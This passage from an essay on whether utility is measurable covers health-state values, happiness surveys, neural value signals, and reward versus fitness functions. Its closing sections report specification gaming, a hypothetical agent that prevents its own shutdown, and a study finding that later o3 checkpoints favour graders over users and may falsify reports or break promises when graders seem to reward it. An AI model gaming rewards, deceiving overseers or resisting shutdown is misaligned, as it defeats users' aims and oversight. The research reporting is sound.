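The standard gamble usually gives higher values than time trade-off. Prospect theory suggests how large the gap could be. Suppose someone considers a year in a certain state worth 0.8 of a healthy year, and counts later years of life as much as earlier ones. Time trade-off then values the state at 0.8. But if this person weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's formula with γ = 0.61, a 95% chance of full health has a weight of only about 0.79. They would refuse the gamble until the chance of full health passed 95%, so the standard gamble would value the same state at about 0.95.

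Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tested whether distortions of this kind explain the real gap. They valued three states by both methods and found significant differences for all three. They also measured each respondent's probability weighting, aversion to losses, and attitude to longer and shorter lives. After they corrected the values for these, no significant differences remained. This is the field's best support for the view that utility behaves like temperature, because the researchers measured the distortions separately and did not choose them to close the gap. Official value sets do not include the correction, though. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) reports a suspicion that uncorrected time trade-off values are too high, because people who hate losing years of life will give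 up too few of them.

Value sets made by broadly similar methods also differ. NICE declined to use an earlier set for England, published in 2018, because independent reviewers doubted its data and modelling, and it called for a new study with stricter checks. The mass laboratories responded to their discrepancies in a similar way. Cheng, Li and Vasan Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, scored the same 7,169 people's questionnaires with both sets. The averages were almost identical, at 0.891 with the new set and 0.885 with the 2018 set. Among people who described their health as very bad, the averages were 0.243 with the new set and 0.313 with the 2018 set. For the treatment that removes slight pain, the 2018 set would give a gain of 0.063 a year instead of 0.056, and a price of about £17,800 per QALY instead of £20,000. Cheng and colleagues point out that such differences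 do not show which set is more accurate, since there is no external gold standard.

Until August 2026, NICE itself used a value set based on interviews from the early 1990s, with only three levels per question. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, recalculated 39 past decisions about treatments as if the new set had been in force:

| Type of treatment | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
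|---|---|---|
| Cancer | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other illnesses, with no extension of life | −37.5% | +61.4% |

This happens because the new set gives most states higher values and puts them closer together. Suppose the value of the untreated state rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and that of the treated state from 0.8 to 0.85. An extra year of life in the untreated state now counts for more, but treating a patient gains only 0.2 a year instead of 0.3. Treatments for migraine and psoriasis were among those rated less cost-effective under the new set, although they work as well as before.

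The two sets rank some pairs of states in opposite orders, so no change of zero and unit could turn one into the other. Part of the disagreement may be because what people care about has changed. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, reports that anxiety and everyday activities matter relatively more in the new set, and mobility and self-care less. But the questionnaire and the interview method also changed, so nobody can say how much of the shift comes from the public's preferences.

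QALYs also require adding up utilities across people, but the representation theorems provide no common unit for doing so. Health economists stipulate one by counting the distance between being dead and being in full health as 1 for everybody, which treats people equally in one sense but is not a measurement. OHE also raises the problem that people answer the interview questions with their own health in mind. When asked instead how a health service should spend its money on dying patients, many prefer improving the patients' remaining time to extending it, whereas the new value set tends to give more weight to extending it.

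A health-state utility is therefore most like Lumifer's example of the consumer price index. A fixed procedure produces it, a public body depends on it, and other reasonable procedures would have produced a different number.

### Measuring experience as it happens

Most of the people in those interviews only imagined being ill. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin proposed measuring experienced utility during the experience, by asking people at each moment how good or bad they feel, with zero as neutral. They called each answer "instant utility" and proposed computing the "total utility" of a whole episode from the series of answers.

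Adding up the answers is legitimate only if they mean more than an order. A pain of 8 is worse than a pain of 4, but is it twice as bad? Kahneman and colleagues dealt with this through a theorem much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They assumed that adding a neutral period to an episode leaves its value unchanged, that raising instant utility at any moment never makes an episode worse, and that replacing part of an episode with a better part improves the whole. Given these assumptions, there is a function v, with v(0) = 0, such that better episodes have a higher value of

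∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t. The function v never falls as u rises, and it converts the raw answers into quantities that we can add.

Durations fix the shape of v, much as probabilities fix the gaps between outcomes in a gamble. If ten minutes at pain level 4 are as bad as five minutes at level 8, level 8 counts twice as much. If they are as bad as two minutes at level 8, level 8 counts five times as much. Somebody still has to make these comparisons, and the people who had the experience may not reliably judge how much its length should count.

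In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues asked 32 students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 degrees Celsius, for a minute. In another trial, the students kept the other hand in equally cold water for a minute and then for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to 15 degrees, which still hurt, but less. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. The usual explanation is that people remember an unpleasant episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

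The longer trial had lower total experienced utility, but higher decision utility if the students' choices reveal their utilities. As with the amnesiac patient's toasters, experienced utility and decision utility can differ even when both are measured perfectly, so reports of experience are an unreliable check on utilities inferred from choices.

*Back to Kahneman*, a recent paper on the proposal, questions how widely the method applies. According to the paper, the answers must capture everything relevant about how good each moment is, and the episode must be independent of any others we might combine it with. Both conditions are hard to meet. A runner in the last mile of a marathon may report severe discomfort while being glad to be there, and a single scale may not register both. A joke is less funny the second time, so we cannot value a day of jokes by adding up the value of each one heard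 alone. The method suits a medical procedure better than a holiday, which people look forward to and remember.

### The trouble with average happiness

Happiness surveys usually collect much less detail than a moment-by-moment record. Researchers commonly ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, then compare the averages of groups, such as parents and people without children.

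The simplest problem with averaging happiness reports is that the order of the answers doesn't determine what scores to give them. Hicks and Allen found the same problem with baskets of goods. Suppose that in one group, 20% are not too happy, 35% pretty happy and 45% very happy, and in a second group, the shares are 10%, 60% and 30%. Scoring the answers 0, 1 and 2 gives the first group an average of 1.25 and the second 1.2. Scoring them 0, 2 and 3 keeps the same order but gives averages of 2.05 and 2.1, so the second group now appears happier.

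Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that the usual remedy also fails. Researchers often assume that each answer is a rough report of an underlying level of happiness, and that these levels follow a bell curve in each group, so that they can estimate each group's mean and spread from the answers. But assuming a bell curve means choosing a scale. If X is a person's happiness on that scale, replacing X with exp(X) keeps everyone in the same order and fits the answers equally well, if the boundaries between answer categories are transformed too.

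For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(cX) is

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2).

Suppose one group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on the original scale, and another has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2. On the scale exp(cX) with c = 1, the first group's average becomes exp(1.5), or 4.48, and the second's becomes exp(1.62), or 5.05. The ranking reverses because the new scale stretches the differences among the second group's happiest members. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, −exp(−cX) with a large enough c reverses the ranking by stretching the differences among the least happy. As Bond and Lang put it in a 2016 draft, some scale in this family always reverses the ranking. The only exception is when the two spreads are exactly equal.

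This is the same exponential function that turned the contestant's utilities U into V, but here researchers still use the ordinary average, so changing the scale changes the conclusion.

Under certain conditions, one group is happier on average on every scale. Roughly, whatever level of happiness we choose, a larger share of that group must be above it. A survey with only three answer categories lets us compare the groups at just two levels, and we can't see how people are distributed above the higher one. Bond and Lang consider the conditions unlikely ever to hold. They examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions in all of them.

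### Replies to Bond and Lang

One reply, proposed by Le-Yu Chen and colleagues in 2022, is to compare medians instead of averages. Stretching the happiness scale keeps people in the same order, so the same person stays in the middle of each group and the difference between two groups' medians can't reverse. This works, but medians don't show how much happiness there is in total, which is what utilitarians and many policymakers want to know. The method also requires everyone to use the survey answers in the same way.

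In a 2022 study, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald compared people's reported feelings with what they did later, using about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Australia, Britain and Germany over periods of up to four decades. They acknowledged that the numbers people give for their feelings are "made-up", since no true scale exists. Yet people who gave lower numbers were later more likely to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood, and more likely to go to hospital. A single number for feelings predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts about the person. Each step down the scale added a roughly similar amount to the chance of leaving.

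cousin_it dismissed survey answers as fake numbers, and this is strong evidence against dismissing them completely. A number that somebody made up at random would not predict a divorce. Whether the straight line also answers Bond and Lang is less clear. It suggests that the steps on the scale are about equal if the chance of leaving rises evenly with true unhappiness. If that chance instead rises in a curve, the steps must be unequal in a way that happens to straighten it. The simpler account seems more likely, especially as the pattern recurs for jobs, partners and homes, but the surveys cannot rule out the other one.

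Response times offer a check that does not depend on later behaviour. People take longer to answer when they are close to the boundary between two answers, so someone who instantly picks "very happy" is probably well above it. This gives researchers some information about the top category that the answers alone do not. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer confirmed the effect in an online experiment in 2023 and used it to test the standard assumptions about how happiness is distributed. Some of the assumptions failed, but overall the times supported the direction of the conventional results. The study responds directly to Bond and Lang by adding the kind of evidence they had shown to be missing.

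People may also use the same scale differently. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) studied this by asking about 3,350 people to rate their own well-being, as well as things that have the same correct answer for everyone. People who gave high ratings to one such item tended to give high ratings to others, and this tendency varied with age, education and other characteristics. Correcting for it changed some standard findings about well-being but not others. However, this method cannot show that people who use a scale the same way for visible things also use it the same way for feelings.

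### Neurons that follow the value of juice

Greaves thought that a good enough discovery about the brain might settle how big the differences in utility are. The best-known candidate comes from a 2006 study in which Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered two monkeys different amounts of two juices and worked out an exchange rate from their choices. If a monkey chose one drop of juice A about as often as three drops of juice B, a drop of A was worth three of B to that monkey on that day. While the monkeys chose, the researchers recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes.

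They found neurons whose firing rate rose or fell with value. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, summarising this line of work, describes three groups of cells. The first tracks the value of a particular juice on offer, the second tracks the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses, and the third tracks only which juice the monkey chooses. At the exchange rate above, a cell in the second group would fire at about the same rate when the monkey chose one drop of A as when it chose three drops of B.

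A sceptic could reply that the neurons respond to some physical property of the juice, such as its sweetness or volume. McDannald, Esber and colleagues had listed this experiment among several open to that objection, and published a note, *Correction* (2014), to acknowledge the case that the neurons respond to value. They thought the strongest argument for value, by far, was that the relative strength of the neurons' responses to the two juices changed from session to session with the relative value that the monkey put on them. A neuron that responded only to volume would not do this, although a combination of responses to several properties might.

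Firing rates would still make an awkward scale for utility, because the same cells adjust to the range of values available. If the best offer in a session becomes twice as valuable, each unit of value changes the firing rate by about half as much. The monkeys' preferences do not change when this happens, which suggests that later stages of the decision correct for the adjustment. Ten extra spikes per second therefore do not represent a fixed amount of value. To convert firing rates into values, an observer needs to know what else was on offer, and learns that from the experiment's design or the monkey's choices.

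### Dopamine and the slope of the utility curve

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire faster when a monkey receives an unexpected drop of juice. After the monkey learns that a light predicts the juice, the neurons respond to the light instead, and if the juice then doesn't come, their firing drops below its usual rate. They appear to signal a reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward predicted. An animal can learn by raising its prediction a little after each positive error and lowering it a little after each negative one.

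Rewards in these theories were usually physical amounts. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, asked whether dopamine neurons respond to utility instead. They first measured the utility of juice for two monkeys from choices alone, using a series of certainty equivalents, the sure amounts a monkey valued as much as a gamble. On one day, for example, a monkey valued 0.76 millilitres for sure as much as an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 millilitres. Both monkeys' utility curves were steepest in the middle. The curves predicted the monkeys' certainty equivalents for 12 new gambles better than the gambles' average amounts of juice did.

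The researchers then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without having to choose. Each gamble had an even chance of two amounts, 0.3 millilitres apart, so the larger amount was always 0.15 millilitres more than the average. If the neurons responded to physical amounts, all three surprises should have had the same effect. If they respond to utility, the error after the larger amount b, when the smaller one is a, is

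u(b) − ½[u(a) + u(b)] = ½[u(b) − u(a)],

which is greatest where the curve is steepest.

| Gamble (millilitres) | Surprise when the larger amount came | Slope of the utility curve | Size of the dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 | +0.15 | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 | +0.15 | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 | +0.15 | Shallow | 0.6 |

The response sizes are in standardised units, relative to the neurons' background activity. The same physical surprise produced a response about twice as large in the steep part of the curve.

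This meets a condition that the laboratory gambles alone could not meet. A method that involves no choosing gave results that fit a curve obtained from choices, and it could easily have failed to. The agreement is coarse, since three points are enough to show a hump but not its exact shape. Only 27 of the 83 neurons showed the difference individually. For disappointing outcomes, the neurons as a whole showed no significant relation to utility, perhaps because their normal firing rate is already so low that it cannot fall much further. Stauffer and colleagues did not average the two monkeys' results because, even with brain recordings, there was no common scale for comparing utility between individuals.

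### Whether the brain needs utilities at all

In 2021, the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not normally represent value on a common scale. Neurons whose activity rises and falls with value in an experiment may be responding to something else that changes with value. A better offer attracts more attention, is more exciting, makes the animal move faster, and differs from a worse one in taste or amount.

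Hayden and Niv also described how an animal could choose well without computing values. It could learn directly what to do in each situation by becoming more likely to repeat actions that turn out well and less likely to repeat those that don't. A monkey that has faced the same two juices thousands of times might have learned to take A when the offer is one drop of A against two of B. People could similarly rely on rules of thumb, such as comparing options on the most important feature and ignoring the rest. An observer could still fit a utility function to the choices of such an animal, and the activity of neurons involved in learning or attention would correlate with it, even though the animal was only choosing as if it maximized utility.

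The proposal that animals choose without using a quantity like utility explains choice better than it explains learning. In learning, something has to determine how much each outcome strengthens an action, and a dopamine signal that follows the slope of the utility curve could do this. The brain would then contain a quantity like utility as a teaching signal, even if the animal never used it when choosing.

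Interventions can help separate these accounts. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, trained mice to choose between juices and found groups of cells similar to those in monkeys. Switching off the area with light made the mice's choices more variable and erratically changed how much they valued one juice relative to the other. This shows that the area matters for choosing, but a mouse that could no longer pay attention to the offers or remember which was which might also choose erratically.

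Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex to shift choices predictably is a harder test of realism than looking for correlations, and the one realists should want. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Katherine Conen and Padoa-Schioppa reported that a weak electric current in this area of monkeys' brains raised the value of the offers and biased choices in the direction they had predicted from how its cells adjust to the range of values on offer. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, presented evidence that the region also helps compare values. These results are harder to explain with Hayden and Niv's alternative than correlations are, though greater attention to an offer could perhaps also make a monkey choose it more often. The experiments involved well-practised choices between juices, which are very different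 from a person's decision about whether to change careers.

The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli doubts that even much better recordings could settle what utility is. In 2013 he distinguished several notions of utility that people often confuse, and gave reasons for economists not to base decision theory on a neural one. *(F)utility Exposed* (Fumagalli 2022) argues that attempts to measure utility in the brain face severe conceptual and evidential problems, and that solving them would still not let the measurements directly inform judgements about welfare. The first claim depends on the state of neuroscience, and has become somewhat less persuasive for monkeys and juice. Better neuroscience would not weaken the second, because to treat a neural quantity as a measure of how well someone's life is going, we need a reason to think that the quantity is what matters, and a recording cannot provide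 that reason.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' forebrains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if the researchers hadn't fed them by hand. But when the researchers put sugar water in the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do when something tastes good. A measure of utility based on dopamine would have given the sugar almost no value to these rats, although they still seemed to enjoy it.

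## Reward functions and fitness functions as numbers written by designers

Neuroscientists have to infer what juice is worth to a monkey from its choices and the activity of its neurons, but the designer of an AI system can often read the number in a file. Squark relied on this when replying to cousin_it that AI researchers must have written many programs around a specific utility function. Whether these numbers are utilities depends on what they do, and a reward function does something quite different from a fitness function.

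### Reward, return and value

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from a depot, along a corridor, to a ward. These three places are its states. The designer's reward function gives −1 for each minute of travel and +10 for handing over the medicine, which ends the trip. The robot always gets from the depot to the corridor in a minute. Each minute in the corridor, it has a 50% chance of reaching the ward and a 50% chance of being blocked by trolleys and staying where it is.

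A reward is the number for one step. The return adds up the rewards for the rest of the trip and usually counts later ones for less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.8, a trip without delays has a return of −1 + 0.8 × (−1) + 0.64 × 10 = 4.6. One blocked minute lowers the return to 2.68.

The value of a state is the average return from that state onwards, given how the robot behaves. The ward has a value of 10. In the corridor, the robot gets −1 and is then equally likely to be in the ward or still in the corridor, so

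V(corridor) = −1 + 0.8 × [½ × 10 + ½ × V(corridor)],

which gives 5. The depot's value is −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3. Of these quantities, the return is the closest to a utility in decision theory, because it gives a number to a complete outcome. Value is the corresponding expected utility.

The designer wrote −1 and 10, but nobody wrote 3 or 5. A robot that doesn't know how often trolleys block the corridor has to estimate values from experience. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, it starts with estimates of, say, 0 and corrects them after every step:

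new estimate = old estimate + α × [reward + γ × estimate for the next state − old estimate].

The quantity in square brackets is the reward prediction error, which dopamine neurons appear to signal. With α at 0.5, two trips without delays produce the estimates in the last column.

| State | Reward on the next step | True value | Estimate after two trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | −1 | 3 | −0.95 |
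| Corridor | −1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Ward | +10 | 10 | 7.5 |

The first trip moves the corridor's estimate from 0 to −0.5. By the second trip the ward's estimate is 5, so the corridor's correction is 0.5 × [−1 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.5] = 1.75, and its new estimate is 1.25. After many more trips, with smaller corrections, the estimates settle close to the true values.

Asking what the corridor is worth to the robot could therefore yield −1, 5 or 1.25, all of them exact. To choose between the corridor and a lift, the robot would compare its estimates. Many systems attach estimates to actions instead of states. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) defines such a "Q-value" as the expected return from selecting an action, and the system is more likely to select actions with higher Q-values.

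Rewards also allow fewer changes of scale than utilities do. Adding a constant to every utility never changes which choice is best, but adding a constant to every reward can change what the robot should do, because trips differ in length. Suppose the robot can also wait in the ward, at the usual −1 a minute. Delivering at once is worth 10, and waiting a minute first is worth −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7. If 4 is added to every reward, delivering at once is worth 14, waiting a minute first is worth 3 + 0.8 × 14 = 14.2, and waiting forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, so the robot does best by never delivering the medicine.

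Some training methods remove the reward's original scale. Oakland University's *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner* describes a common recipe for teaching language models to reason. The model attempts each problem 16 to 64 times and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 12 are correct, the figures are 0.58 and −1.73, so a success counts for more on a hard problem. Rewards of 30 and 10 instead of 1 and 0 would give the same figures.

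When a designer wants two things at once, someone has to decide how much each counts. *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (2026) trains a program to search for combinations of extra terms that physicists could add to their standard theory of particles. The program receives reward for improving the theory's fit to data and, at the end of each search, for finding a combination unlike those already in an archive. A parameter controls how much novelty counts relative to fit. A colleague could double that parameter without either physicist having made a measurement error, because its value is chosen, not measured.

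### Breeding programs by score

Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, starts with a population of random programs. The system runs each program on a set of test cases and scores the results with the fitness function. It then selects programs to copy, giving better odds to those with better scores. Crossover swaps parts between two copies, and mutation replaces part of a copy with random code. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until a program scores well enough or time runs out.

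Suppose the designer wants a formula that matches x² + x + 1 at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2, where the correct answers are 1, 1, 3 and 7. The designer has three candidates.

| Program | Answers | Total absolute error | Total squared error | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + x | 0, 0, 2, 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| x² + 1 | 2, 1, 2, 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 2x + 1 | −1, 1, 3, 5 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

If fitness depends on absolute error, the three programs tie. Squared error penalises large misses more heavily, so it ranks x² + x first. A designer who counts exact answers gets the opposite order, with 2x + 1 first. Anyone can compute these scores to any precision, and two computers will get the same result, but no further computation could show which score is the program's real fitness.

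The least accurate program by squared error, 2x + 1, may also be the most useful. It can be written as x + (x + 1). If crossover replaces the second term of x² + x with the part (x + 1), the result is x² + (x + 1), which is correct everywhere. Mutation could turn x² + 1 into x² + x by replacing the 1 with an x, but that would not lower the absolute error.

The selection method determines how much information the scores carry. In a tournament, the system draws a few programs at random and copies the one with the best score. In proportional selection, a program's chance of being copied is its share of the population's total fitness, so the designer must first convert errors into scores that rise as programs improve. The table uses squared errors, written e, and two reasonable conversions. Each tournament in the table is between two programs drawn independently.

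| Program | Proportional, fitness 1/(1 + e) | Proportional, fitness 10 − e | Tournament, either fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + x | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| x² + 1 | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| 2x + 1 | 24% | 17% | 11% |

A tournament uses only the order of the scores, like Pareto's scale of preferences, so both conversions give the same chances. In proportional selection, adding 100 to every score in the middle column makes the programs' chances almost equal, at 34%, 33% and 33%, even though the differences between their scores stay the same. The method therefore needs a scale with a fixed zero, such as mass, whereas expected utility theory works with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which has no fixed zero.

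Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, keeps the cycle of scoring and selection but uses language models to propose changes to the code. The user writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores, and the best programs so far go into the prompt as examples for the next proposals. In one search, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Its developers also reported that using several scores often improved results on the one they cared about. They attributed this to the more varied examples the language model receives when programs are good in different ways. A designer may therefore include a score only because it helps the search.

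Fitness scores meet most of cousin_it's standards for true numbers, but they are poor evidence for utility. The formula 2x + 1 contains no reference to its own score and doesn't choose anything. If the fitness function is anyone's utility function, it belongs to the designer, who uses it to choose between programs.

### Which goals a reward can express

A reward function is closer to a utility function than a fitness function is, because the system that receives the reward makes choices. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received step by step. If this were true without exception, every goal would have a utility function.

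Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). They treat a goal as a preference ordering over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, meaning sequences of what an agent observes and does. They then ask when a Markov reward can represent it. A Markov reward depends only on the current step and ignores how the agent got there. Four of their axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different continuations, A and B. In terms of utilities, it requires

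u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ × [u(A) − u(B)].

For the robot, being in the ward is worth 5 more than being in the corridor. If it has to travel for a minute first in both cases, the difference must shrink to 0.8 × 5 = 4. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom purely in terms of preferences, as indifference between two lotteries. When γ is 1, for example, a coin flip between "t, then A" and B must be exactly as good as a coin flip between "t, then B" and A.

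Their theorem says that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, ranks the lotteries in the same order by expected return. So the reward hypothesis holds for exactly the goals that obey the axioms. People who make Allais's choices violate independence, so no reward function represents their preferences. Someone who likes variety at dinner violates the fifth axiom. They prefer pasta after fish and fish after pasta, so the earlier step reverses the preference instead of shrinking it. The usual fix is to include yesterday's dinner in today's state, much as decision theorists include in an outcome every detail that matters to the choice.

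David Abel and colleagues had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that this repair is sometimes necessary. They considered three types of task: a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule for what to do in each state), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (the paths an agent can take). They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

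For example, suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms and lights a red or a blue lamp in each. The designer wants the rooms to have different colours and doesn't mind which room gets which, so red–blue and blue–red should both have a higher return than red–red and blue–blue. A Markov reward can only assign a fixed value to each colour in each room, which makes four values. The returns of red–blue and blue–red together include all four values, and so do the returns of red–red and blue–blue, with the same discounts. The two pairs of policies therefore have the same total return, so red–blue and blue–red can't both have a higher return than red–red and blue–blue.

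The designer could settle for one acceptable policy and reward red in the first room and blue in the second, or could add the colour of the last lamp to the robot's state. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

In 2023 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that a Markov reward cannot express most tasks in each of three other classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks that call for caution about risk, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. For example, a designer might want the hospital robot to reach the ward while always remaining able to return to the depot. In 2024 Rohan Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and concluded that none was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

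Years earlier, a commenter under cousin_it's post had described one such goal, which was to maximize average utility while keeping the chance of a very bad result below a limit. The commenter saw nothing incoherent about it. An agent with this goal violates continuity, because if a lottery is already at the limit, adding even a tiny further chance of disaster makes it unacceptable. By Bowling and colleagues' theorem, nobody can write a reward function for this agent, although its goal is clear.

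### From the designer's wishes to the written function

Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer may write a different one. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post about how training shapes AI systems, gives the example of someone who wants to be healthier and builds a powerful agent whose reward depends on their heart rate, sleep and steps. The person wants the agent to suggest exercises and encourage them, but it could get more reward by forcing them to exercise forever and preventing anyone from switching it off. This is usually called specification gaming, because the agent satisfies the reward function as written but defeats its purpose.

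The commenter meant this as a caricature, but milder cases have happened. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

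Fitness functions have the same weakness. Consider the formula

x² + x + 1 + x(x + 1)(x − 1)(x − 2).

The last term is zero when x is −1, 0, 1 or 2, so the formula has no error on the four test cases and gets a perfect score from every fitness function considered so far. At x = 3, it gives 37 instead of the correct 13. The designer, like AlanCrowe's economist who settled for the market price, has an exact number for something slightly different from what they wanted.

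Human utility has no direct counterpart to this problem. If the contestant's choices give the bicycle a utility of 0.7, that number can misdescribe the contestant's preferences, but it can't fall short of a specification, because nobody wrote it to determine what the contestant wants.

### From the written function to the trained system's goals

Training adjusts a system so that it gets more reward. In a 2022 LessWrong post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that this doesn't necessarily make the system want reward, so the reward function isn't necessarily its utility function. In the usual methods, the training algorithm uses reward to change the network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. The network itself may never represent the reward.

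Turner describes a robot rewarded for putting away trash. Training might strengthen a computation such as "if trash is in the centre of view, grab it". *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes this as an example of a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. A robot made up of such patterns pursues trash. It would pursue reward itself only if training had also strengthened patterns aimed at reward, and training won't strengthen button-pressing if the robot never tries pressing its own reward button.

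The argument is weaker for some designs. A system that simulates the results of its actions and picks the one with the highest predicted reward does seek reward, because its designers built it to. A system without foresight could also come to interfere with its reward. The commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that if a system tampers with its reward slightly and by accident, training could repeatedly strengthen the tampering until it becomes reliable. But Turner was right that getting reward is different from pursuing it. In another 2022 paper, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it got reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, although the reward function did not depend on direction.

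Language models can read and reason about how people grade them, which raises the question in a new form. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a version of a model from late in its training was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data near the request suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

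Such reasoning suggests that the model seeks its grader's approval, but it is a poor measure of reward-seeking. A model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match its behaviour. Behaviour alone is also a poor measure, because a model that tries to please the grader and a model that tries to do the task properly act alike whenever the grader rewards doing the task properly. Højmark and colleagues therefore defined reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences cause its behaviour, and set out to change those beliefs.

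They did this by training models further on invented papers, news articles and textbooks written as if some fact were true. In one experiment, the documents implied that the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to write a repeated operation in the programming language Python, over ordinary loops. If the model then wrote more comprehensions, it might have been seeking the grader's reward, but it might also have inferred that users liked comprehensions too, or have written more of them simply because the documents had mentioned them.

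To separate these explanations, the researchers made two copies of the model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader preferred comprehensions while another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

(how often the first copy uses comprehensions) − (how often the second copy uses them).

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. The gap would be 100 if the copies always followed the grader's preference, and −100 if they always followed the other party's. It would be 0 if they used comprehensions equally often regardless of who liked them.

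Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. On three harmless features of coding style, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, even against the stated wishes of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as the user and a fictional EU regulation, the gap stayed small and changed less. So the training had made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

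The same happened in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports for a regulator. The documents implied either that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. These beliefs had little effect on the early version of the model but a large effect on the late one. A model like the late one might pass an honesty test only because it believes the test rewards honesty.

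Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose motives they had some reason to know, which researchers who measure human utility can rarely do. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy favoured. They then tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. A second model with the same kind of training, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's impression that it had picked up the habit of exploiting flaws less strongly.

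This is close to the experiment a realist about utility would want. The researchers changed one supposed inner state, a belief, and the late model's behaviour shifted as if a fairly stable aim of satisfying the grader were guiding it. But the result doesn't show that the reward function is the model's utility function. The model acted on its beliefs about a grader described in invented documents, and such beliefs can be false. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

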